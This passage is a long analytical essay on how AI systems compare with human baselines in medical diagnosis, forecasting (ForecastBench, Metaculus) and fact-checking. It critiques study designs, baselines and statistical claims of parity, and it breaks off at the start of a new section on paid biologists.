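The abstract mentions "a baseline of hundreds of physicians", but most of them took part in earlier studies whose cases the researchers reused. For example, 553 practitioners, including residents and nurse practitioners, had estimated probabilities for five primary care cases. The baseline for the emergency-room comparison was the two physicians, who specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine.

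Everyone worked from text alone. This made the test fairer to the model, because the physicians could not use abilities it lacked, such as noticing that a patient was gray and sweating. But it also means that o1 beat doctors who were reading records, not doctors at the bedside. The text came from people who had seen the patients. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later records contained the treating doctors' examinations and reasoning. The model's score of almost 80 percent at admission therefore depended partly on the treating doctors' work.

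The study tested second opinions and did not score those treating doctors, so it doesn't show how often o1 would have corrected a mistake in the patient's actual care. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors mainly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. Naming the disease often comes later.

They nevertheless describe the results as superhuman in every experiment, which is too strong even for their own data. On six older diagnostic cases, the preview version of o1 scored about 20 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). On five cases about managing a patient's care, it scored 49 points higher than physicians who could use internet search and medical reference works. This second result is harder to dismiss, although five cases are very few.

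### Members of the public with a chatbot

In the studies so far, a researcher or a medical record supplied the facts, but someone at home has to decide what to tell the chatbot and what to make of its reply. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Members of the public read about a medical situation and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Some used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

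The control group is the right baseline for a person who has no doctor at hand, because it shows what they would have decided without a chatbot. The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. They identified the right condition in only about 35 percent of cases, according to Salisbury's *BMJ* column, *AI medical chatbots* (2026). The models were far more accurate when the researchers gave them the same written cases directly.

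Salisbury writes that chatbots "arrive at the right diagnosis" in 35 percent of cases, but that figure measures how often users reached the right diagnosis with a chatbot's help. Users can leave out an important symptom when they describe the case, or pick the wrong item from the model's list of possibilities. Testing the model alone misses both errors. Salisbury adds that developers often test chatbots on AI-simulated patients, and that the chatbots do much better with these than with real people.

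The physician Robert Wachter uses the study to argue that patients usually don't know which details matter, so someone has to draw those details out. Another physician writes in the essay *AI Isn't Ready for Your Patients* that the study clarified what doctors do in the exam room.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, call it "just a bad study". In a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, they object that the participants were not ill but were describing someone else's case, and left out some detail. In their example, the written case mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life, but the participant told the chatbot about a bad headache. They argue that a patient who actually had the worst headache of their life would have said so.

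They have a point about the headache. Pain is hard to forget, and a sudden, extreme headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, so omitting that detail could change the answer. But real patients also leave things out, because they are frightened or embarrassed or don't see why a trip last month matters. The control group also worked from written cases, so the artificial setup may explain why both groups scored low better than it explains why the chatbot didn't help. It could still have hurt the chatbot users more, because they had to convey the details in a conversation, while the control group could think about the text directly.

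The study used 2024 chatbots, and newer ones might ask better follow-up questions. Repeating the trial with current models and people who have real symptoms would answer most of these objections.

### The JAMA essay and the American Medical Association

In August 2026, Emanuel and Baker-Butler made a larger claim in a *JAMA* essay written with the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" concludes that it probably will. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argue that language models already surpass physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They predict that AI could be ready to work alone on "some, maybe many" such tasks by 2030.

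The paper also argues that a doctor who checks the AI model's work will tend to make it worse. It cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which combining people with an AI model improved the results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. This part of the argument depends on the human baseline, because whether a doctor should check the model depends on which of them is more accurate in that kind of work.

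The cited evidence uses several baselines. In a test of Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversations, expert physicians judged how well AMIE and 20 primary care physicians questioned actors playing patients. For drawing out the patient's complaint, AMIE got favorable ratings 97 percent of the time and the physicians 50 percent. But everyone communicated by text, which is the normal way to use a chatbot, while most doctors are used to seeing and hearing the patient.

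In another study, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 percent for 20 internal medicine physicians, who reviewed only 302 of the cases. The study also relies on the DxO preprint, in which the doctors had no reference tools.

There is less evidence from real patients, but it is more relevant. In a randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care. The baseline here is ordinary care, including its delays. The system may have done better only because patients could use it between appointments, but that would still benefit them.

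Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply to Wachter adds a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. A physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. Emanuel and Baker-Butler report that the physicians' recommendations were worse than the system's. Of all the studies, this one best answers the complaint that AI does well only on tidy written cases, although it compares recommendations rather than patients' outcomes.

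| Evidence | Human baseline | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 20 primary care physicians, typing | Actors |
| DxO preprint | Physicians without reference tools | Published cases |
| Insulin trial | Standard care | Real patients |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | Physicians who could see the AI system's advice | Real patients |
| Bean and colleagues | The public, using their usual sources | Written cases |

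The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, relies on the study in the last row of the table. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objected that some of the studies in the essay were simulations rather than the blinded experiments that medicine treats as its gold standard, and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion. He pointed to the February study, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site that summarized Wired's report.

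Whyte is right that simulations can't show how patients would fare, and Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports a similar objection from the cardiologist Eric Topol. But the study Whyte prefers was also a simulation, in which participants acted out written cases just as the actors did in the AMIE study. Blinding is also separate from realism, since the AMIE test was both simulated and double-blind.

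The two studies also have different comparison groups. Bean and colleagues found that a chatbot did not help people who had no doctor. They did not test whether a doctor would have done better than the chatbot, which the AMA needs to show if the dispute is about accuracy.

Whyte's other argument does not depend on accuracy. He told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that he didn't think people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also wrote, as quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, that medicine is "not a collection of tasks". If he means that doctors comfort patients and take responsibility for them, chatbots' diagnostic scores neither support nor refute his argument.

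The Medical Republic also points out the authors' interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and his father has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check the authors' choice of studies, but they don't change what the studies found. The article also notes that Forbes described the essay as new research, when it was an opinion piece.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, went further than the essay in late September 2026, when he said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). Supporting that claim would require comparing AI with the country's best doctors in each field, and neither the 20 physicians in the AMIE study nor the two in Boston were chosen to represent them.

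Emanuel and his colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence in their *JAMA* article comes from simulations. Emanuel told Southwick that few studies had taken place in real clinics, which he blamed partly on unsettled rules about liability and payment. He also said that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose their patients. In the reply to Wachter, he and Baker-Butler cite an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Even if that estimate is accurate, showing that AI would do better requires counting a model's errors among the same kinds of patients.

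## Forecasting: the public, prediction crowds, superforecasters and paid professionals

Forecasts, unlike some diagnoses, can eventually be checked, because the event either happens or it doesn't. But the share of correct forecasts means little on its own, since anyone can correctly predict every sunrise. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasting ability can therefore only be measured by comparing forecasters with each other. AI models have been compared with members of the public, prediction crowds, paid professionals and superforecasters, who are people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The results have varied with the comparison group.

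### The Brier score and why crowds are hard to beat

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

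In this invented example, three people forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates and whether a mayor will resign. The bank cuts rates, and the mayor doesn't resign.

| Forecaster | Rate cut | Resignation | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 60% | 0.185 |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 0.130 |
| Chloe | 70% | 50% | 0.170 |
| Mean of the three | 70% | 40% | 0.125 |

The mean forecast scores better than any of the three people. Ana was too sure that the mayor would go and Ben was too doubtful about the rate cut, and averaging cancels part of each error. On any question, the Brier score of the mean forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, which measures how far apart they are. For the rate cut, that is 0.117 minus 0.027, or 0.090. The mean forecast therefore never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and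 it scores better whenever they differ.

Forecasting sites often use the median, which lacks this guarantee but usually has a similar advantage.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider a forecaster who knows only how often each kind of event happens. This forecaster can expect a score of 0.25 on events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 on events that happen 5 percent of the time. Someone who answers many questions about rare events will look skilled even if they are not.

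Calibration is not enough either. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In an example from the same paper, 100 cardinals are eligible to become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10 percent to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. The second forecaster is worse calibrated on this small set but much more useful, and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

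### ForecastBench and its two human groups

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from questions that nobody could yet answer. Every night a program draws questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events such as elections or assign probabilities to them. The other five are databases, which the program uses to fill in question templates, such as whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than it is today.

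Every two weeks the program draws 1,000 questions for the models, an equal number from each source. About half of the questions in the full collection concern security and defense, and drawing equally from each source limits this skew.

For the human baseline, the researchers used 200 of the questions and two groups of people. The first was 500 members of the public, recruited through Facebook and Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants. Each had an hour to answer 20 questions and explain the answers, an average of three minutes per question. The second group was 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. They first answered 20 questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions.

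Karger and colleagues scored the median forecasts of the public and the superforecasters, so both human baselines are crowd aggregates. The public's median came from about 49 answers per question and the superforecasters' from about eight. The superforecasters also had more time and could learn from one another, so talent alone does not explain their lead over the public.

The table shows the main results from 2024, with the two kinds of question given equal weight in the overall score.

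| Forecaster | Database questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown the market's forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown it | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Superforecasters clearly beat the best model, Claude (p < 0.001), even though the 95 percent intervals overlap (0.076 to 0.116 for superforecasters, 0.099 to 0.146 for Claude). Both answered the same questions, and a surprising event raises everyone's score, so the difference between them on each question varies much less than the scores themselves.

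Claude, the best model, tied with the public overall only because the test mixed two kinds of questions. It did better than the public on database questions and worse on market questions.

Many of the market questions were still open when Karger and colleagues calculated these scores. For those, they measured how far each forecast was from the market's latest forecast, reasoning that markets tend to approach the truth as the deadline nears. Until such a question resolved, they were judging everyone else against one crowd of people, and a model could score well by agreeing with that crowd.

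### The Center for AI Safety's claim

Also in September 2024, the Center for AI Safety announced that FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o, had already overtaken people. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote that it did better than experienced forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. They called the bot superhuman because such crowds usually outperform any individual.

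This reasoning has merit, because matching a good crowd is harder than beating a typical member of it. But the evidence was thin. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting site Metaculus and others, the bot scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952. With so few questions, a single forecast of 90 percent for an event that didn't happen adds 0.0046 to the average score, more than twice the gap between the bot and the crowd.

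The bot was also behind the crowd, with a score of 0.0999, until the researchers adjusted its probabilities. They used Platt scaling, a formula that corrects a forecaster's tendency to be too cautious or too confident, but did not apply it to the crowd. Adjusting both or neither might have reversed the result.

Most of the criticism concerned leaked information. The researchers had tested the bot on past events, a method called backtesting, and had tried to hide the outcomes from it. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong post about the announcement, asked how they had dealt with such leaks. Another offered to bet that the bot would do worse on future events, and added that even the advertised performance would not make it superhuman.

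The center argued that the test questions had resolved after GPT-4o's training data ended, and that the bot and the crowd had access to equally recent information. The researchers also filtered out articles that obviously revealed what happened later. But Danny Halawi, a coauthor of the ForecastBench paper, reported informally that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. His test directly addressed the worry about question choice, since a lead of 0.0018 on one site's questions might easily disappear on another set.

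ForecastBench also tested GPT-4o. When given recent news and the market forecasts, the model scored 0.133, compared with the superforecasters' 0.096. FiveThirtyNine used its own search method and might have done better, but the result makes it less likely that GPT-4o has a large hidden forecasting ability.

### How a backtest can leak the answer

Paleka and colleagues explain several ways that a model in a backtest can benefit from information that people didn't have.

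A model's training data may include events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place. They concede that this could have been a guess, because press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting.

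Search engines also leak information about later events, even when the user restricts results by date. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search rankings can reflect later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, although few people connected that date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

The center filtered out articles with obvious leaks, but this solves only part of the problem. Suppose an old article predicted that a merger would fail, and the newspaper later updated it to say that the merger had gone through. The filter removes the whole article, including the wrong prediction that would have misled a forecaster at the time. As a result, the model looks more accurate than it would have been then.

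The choice of questions can also give away the answer. For example, a tester in 2025 could run a backtest with a question that someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the model could work out that the tester would already know the outcome only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one 2024 dataset and at least 10 percent in another.

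A model can match a crowd of human forecasters without any skill if it copies their forecast. Many test questions come from sites where forecasters have posted probabilities for months, and the model may find these probabilities through search or in its training data. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

They argue that a backtest can't rule out that these flaws inflated its result, so a claim to have matched the best human forecasters needs a test on events that haven't happened yet. They don't claim to have shown that the flaws inflated any particular result.

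Such a test can still be unfair if people and models forecast on different dates. Suppose a crowd says on Monday that a bill has a 60 percent chance of passing. A committee approves the bill on Wednesday, and on Thursday a model says 90 percent. If the bill passes, the crowd scores 0.16 and the model 0.01, but the model may have done better only because it had Wednesday's news. In ForecastBench, the questions were available to people ten days before the deadline and to models only one day before. Karger and colleagues consider the two groups equally informed at the deadline, but someone who answered early and didn't revise would have missed about a week of news.

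### From a clear gap to likely parity

By October 2025, models had passed the public but not the superforecasters. In an update to ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The public's median had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year after adjustment for difficulty. If that continued, they would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

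The Forecasting Research Institute announced the update in *How well can large language models predict the future*. A reader objected to comparing one model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters. The objection was reasonable, since a single superforecaster would have been easier to beat. It applies less to the systems that now lead the ranking, because many of them also combine several models' forecasts.

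Another problem is that the superforecasters have not taken part in ForecastBench since 2024, so the newest models have answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 on the old questions and a reference model scored 0.14. On new questions, a new system scores 0.13 and the same reference model scores 0.17. The new system's raw score is worse than the superforecasters', but both beat the reference model by 0.04, so the adjustment would rank them as equal.

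This adjustment only works if the reference model stays equally good at forecasting. As its training data get older, they contain less of the information needed for new questions, so its score may worsen even if the questions are no harder. If this decline isn't accounted for, the adjustment will overstate the difficulty of the new questions and give the newer system too much credit.

In March 2026, FRI also began reporting scores on a scale where forecasting a 50 percent chance every time scores 50 percent and perfect foresight scores 100 percent. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the new scale did not change the ranking and superforecasters still led on both kinds of question. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in their reputation.

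AI systems matched the superforecasters on database questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

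FRI tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If DeepMind's system were equally accurate, it would still trail the superforecasters by at least this much about 14 percent of the time. Its result therefore doesn't rule out equal accuracy, but it isn't strong evidence for it either. Cassi's result is much more consistent with equal accuracy.

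FRI said the results pointed more to parity than to AI systems being better, and that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the second point more sharply, objecting that each claim of parity relies on "a frozen human baseline from a single 2024 engagement". The objection is serious whoever makes it, because superforecasters in 2026 could use much better AI tools than they had in 2024, and might do better or worse on the newer questions. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which would replace much of the extrapolation with a direct comparison.

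Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions has another weakness. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses the market price that ForecastBench supplies with each question as its baseline. As of August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price. None had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A program that simply copied the price would therefore have been hard for either to beat. The lead shows that Cassi's system is accurate, but not that its forecasts contain information the market price lacks.

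### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has people and bots forecast the same future events in the same season, which avoids both the old baseline and the backtest. Its human team is ten professional forecasters, called Pros, whom it chooses for their record on the site and the clarity of their reasoning.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the spring of 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions that counted, and the Pros answered 99 of these. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros did not answer. Choosing them by the 99 shared questions would have picked some bots that were merely lucky on those questions, and the comparison would then have counted the same luck again.

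The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts and had only the last hour and a half of the same period, but they could always use the latest news. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. It is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). Suppose the bots gave an event a 60 percent chance and the Pros gave it 75 percent. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(60/75), or about −22. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(40/25), or about +47, because the bots gave that outcome 40 percent and the Pros gave it 25 percent. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative average means the Pros did better.

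| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The interval for summer is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives for the difference between the teams. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did. An average of −1.25 means about 1 percent less, so the bots closed nearly all of the gap within a year.

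In spring the Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. Metaculus also reports that the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on questions that asked for a number. These groups are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, but the bots might have won a tournament with more numerical questions.

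*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the Pros also use language models, so their forecasts are not a purely human baseline. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. If better models help the Pros as well as the bots, the gap between them can stay the same while both improve.

### Teams, all the bots and individuals

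In summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, but the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as poor as the best bots' result in 2024. The small gap between the two teams of ten therefore does not mean that a typical bot is as good as a typical professional. Adding forecasters usually improves a crowd's forecast, but only if they know something useful. The weaker bots seem to have pulled the combined forecast away from those of the better bots.

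Pros did better than bots in the individual rankings. In the summer ranking, which included both, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten. In spring, they had taken nine of the top ten, and only two bots had beaten any Pro.

| Comparison in summer 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten best bots combined, against ten Pros combined | Pros ahead by 0.26, not significant |
| All 274 bots combined, against ten Pros combined | Pros ahead by 12.08 |
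| Bots and Pros ranked individually | Pros in the first four places |

The Pros led the bots by more individually than as a team, possibly because they could read one another's forecasts. If they moved toward a shared view, each would benefit from the group's knowledge before Metaculus combined their answers, leaving less disagreement for the median to smooth out. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts could cancel more of their errors. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is consistent with the mathematics of combining forecasts.

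Individual places also depend more on luck and on the ranking rule. Metaculus ranks by total points, which rewards answering every question. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average among the leading entrants but came 15th because it had answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can also raise its chance of coming first by taking risks. If many questions depend on one election, a bot that treats the result as certain will score very well or very badly on all of them. Among hundreds of bots, some that took such risks are likely to finish near the top.

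The individual ranking is most relevant to someone who wants to hire one forecaster, and on the summer results the safest choice was still one of the best Pros. For a company that can run ten bots and combine their answers, the team score is more relevant. The score for all 274 bots is useful to hardly anyone, because the bad ones can be left out.

### Why no significant difference is not parity

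The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were exactly equal, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction about 93.5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equal. A small or noisy test can produce a high p-value even when one side is clearly better.

Metaculus's results show the danger of treating a statistically insignificant gap as parity. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots trailed the Pros by 8.9 points, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.079), but the Pros clearly won the seasons before and after. Metaculus also warned that the narrow result in spring 2026 "should not be confused with a tie".

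Researchers can support a claim of parity with an equivalence test. Before they see the results, they set a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then have to show that the true difference, in either direction, is probably within this margin. In the common version of the test, the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference must fall inside the margin.

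If Metaculus had chosen a margin of 5 points, the spring result would have passed the test and the summer result would have narrowly failed. At that margin, the bots would typically give the actual outcome about 5 percent less probability than the Pros, for example 57 percent instead of 60. The published figures imply a 90 percent interval of about −4.3 to 1.8 for spring, which lies inside the margin, and about −5.5 to 5 for summer, which extends just outside it. The summer gap was closer to zero, but the average was less certain because the scores varied more.

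With a margin of 3 points, both seasons would fail. Researchers therefore have to choose the margin before they see the intervals, because afterwards they can always find one that gives the answer they want. The margin should also depend on how the forecasts will be used, since a newspaper that publishes election odds could ignore a difference that would cost a trading firm a lot of money.

A strict margin requires many questions. If scores varied as they did in spring and the teams were exactly equal, Metaculus would need about 700 shared questions for an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 2 points. That is seven times as many as the Pros answered. Even 700 might be too few, because one war or election can decide many questions at once, and related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

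FRI's finding has the same gap. Its p-values show that the data do not rule out equality between the best systems and the superforecasters, but FRI did not state a margin. To show equivalence, it would also have to include the uncertainty of its extrapolation from 2024. The word "likely" in its headline fairly describes the evidence, but readers can easily take "statistically indistinguishable" as a stronger claim than it is.

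### The open Metaculus Cup

People and bots can both enter the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with a few dozen questions each season. In spring 2026, people came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first.

People choose whether to enter the Cup, which questions to answer and how much work to put in. Some update their forecasts every day, while others answer a few questions and stop. A bot can answer every question. The table shows where Metaculus's own simple bots placed in three Cups, both among everyone and among people who answered more than 75 percent of the questions.

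| Cup | Place among all entrants | Place among frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In the spring Cup, the bot was in the top 3 percent of all entrants but in the lower half of those who had answered most of the questions. Everyone ahead of it belonged to that smaller group. Many of the people ranked below it had hardly taken part, so calling it "better than 97 percent of human forecasters" would be misleading about its ability, even though it matches the ranking.

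The Cup can also make a bot look worse than it is. With over a thousand human entrants and only about 50 questions, some people will finish near the top by luck, and a good bot may finish behind them. Contests also reward risk-taking. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately chose answers to improve the chance of winning, even where this made individual forecasts less accurate.

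De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. The bots' high rankings do show that they can compete with serious human forecasters on live questions, which the bots of 2024 could not. The series with the Pros is better evidence of how large any remaining gap is, because both teams faced the same questions and Metaculus chose their members before comparing the teams.

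By November 2026, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. The evidence supports "equal" for the best specialized systems, if it means within a few points. The support for "beat" comes mostly from the Cup, since the Pros were still slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons.

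Alexander adds that success on traditional questions may not carry over to other kinds, such as conditional questions, which ask, for instance, how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. When FRI tested conditional questions about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind superforecasters on these questions, but new results were not yet available.

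People and AI systems have both done badly on questions about AI itself. As an example of how both have underestimated the speed of AI progress, Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best forecasters of both kinds gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A 5 percent forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. If people and AI systems both gave that forecast, a comparison would find them equal even though both were badly wrong.

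## Factual errors: crowd workers, encyclopedia articles and journalists

A model's factual errors are fairly easy to count because most factual claims, unlike forecasts, can be looked up at once. It is harder to find out how many errors people would have made. Researchers have tried crowd workers, Wikipedia's volunteers and paid biologists as the baseline, but one of the most widely reported studies, of AI answers about the news, had no human baseline.

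### A fact-checking program against crowd workers

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a fact-checking program, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), and claimed that its performance was "superhuman". SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search Google for evidence on each one, and decide whether the results support it. If a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and has eight lanes, SAFE checks the date and the number of lanes separately.

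The researchers compared SAFE's verdicts with those of crowd workers on about 16,000 facts. VentureBeat reports that the two agreed 72 percent of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It also cost about a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

These figures allow a rough estimate of SAFE's lead. When SAFE and a crowd worker agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracy differs only on the 28 percent of facts where they disagree. SAFE was correct on about 76 percent of those and the crowd workers on at most 24 percent, so SAFE's lead across all the facts was at least about 15 percentage points. Even if every shared verdict was correct, SAFE's accuracy was about 93 percent and the crowd workers' was at most 79 percent.

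Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry's claims, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", not better than a real fact-checker. He compared this use of the word to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that SAFE needed testing against experts, and called for more information on the crowd workers' qualifications, pay and methods.

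Marcus is right to object to the word "superhuman". A professional who judged 95 percent of these facts correctly would beat SAFE, and the experiment can't show how many professionals would. But crowd workers are a sensible baseline for a developer who would otherwise pay them to check thousands of chatbot answers. That developer could reasonably switch to SAFE without knowing how it compares with magazine fact-checkers.

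Experts make mistakes too, so researchers have to measure their accuracy instead of assuming it. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in their own fields without assistance. The researchers had hidden among these some claims that they already knew to be true or false. The false ones contained realistic errors that the researchers had inserted, and the true ones were narrow claims that they had confirmed against the cited source. The paper presents the study as evidence that expert verification is unreliable. This is a good way to test any human baseline, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

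### Gene articles against Wikipedia

Researchers can use text that people have already published as the human baseline, instead of testing people. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, used PaperQA2 to write Wikipedia-style articles about 240 human genes and compared them with Wikipedia's own articles on the same genes. PaperQA2 is a system that searches scientific papers, follows their citations and writes answers from the passages it finds.

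Four expert researchers graded statements from both sets without knowing which was which. The table leaves out statements that they marked as not applicable.

| | PaperQA2's articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported by the source | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

The graders were told to judge only whether a statement was correct according to the source it cited, so a statement marked "not supported" could still be true. A true statement failed if its source didn't contain the relevant detail, or if the citation led to a large database that the reader would have to search.

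Skarlinski and colleagues then sorted the unsupported statements by type of problem. In 10 of PaperQA2's 23 and 16 of Wikipedia's 42, the problem was the citation, and another source in the article probably supported the claim. The more serious cases contradicted their sources, went too far beyond them or had no support in any of them. PaperQA2 had 12 of these and Wikipedia had 26, or about 7 and 15 percent of all the statements. PaperQA2 still did better, but the study did not measure how often either set of articles was wrong about genes.

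How the researchers sampled statements also affected the rates. In an earlier version of the test, they used only single sentences with one source and did not match the genes, and both PaperQA2 and Wikipedia had lower rates of unsupported statements.

Wikipedia is a good baseline for a student who would otherwise look up the gene there, but it is a poor measure of how well biologists can write about genes. Nobody paid Wikipedia's editors or assigned them a gene, and several of them may have worked on an article years apart. PaperQA2 was instructed to cite a source for each part of its answer. A biologist with the same instructions and a few days' pay might have left far fewer statements unsupported. The result is also weak evidence about Wikipedia's articles on famous people or wars, which many more readers see and can correct.

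The comparison favored Wikipedia in one respect, because the researchers chose only from genes whose articles were more than stubs. Of the 19,255 human genes that code for proteins, only 3,639 had such an article. Wikipedia had a few lines or nothing on the other four in five.

### Paid biologists with a week to search

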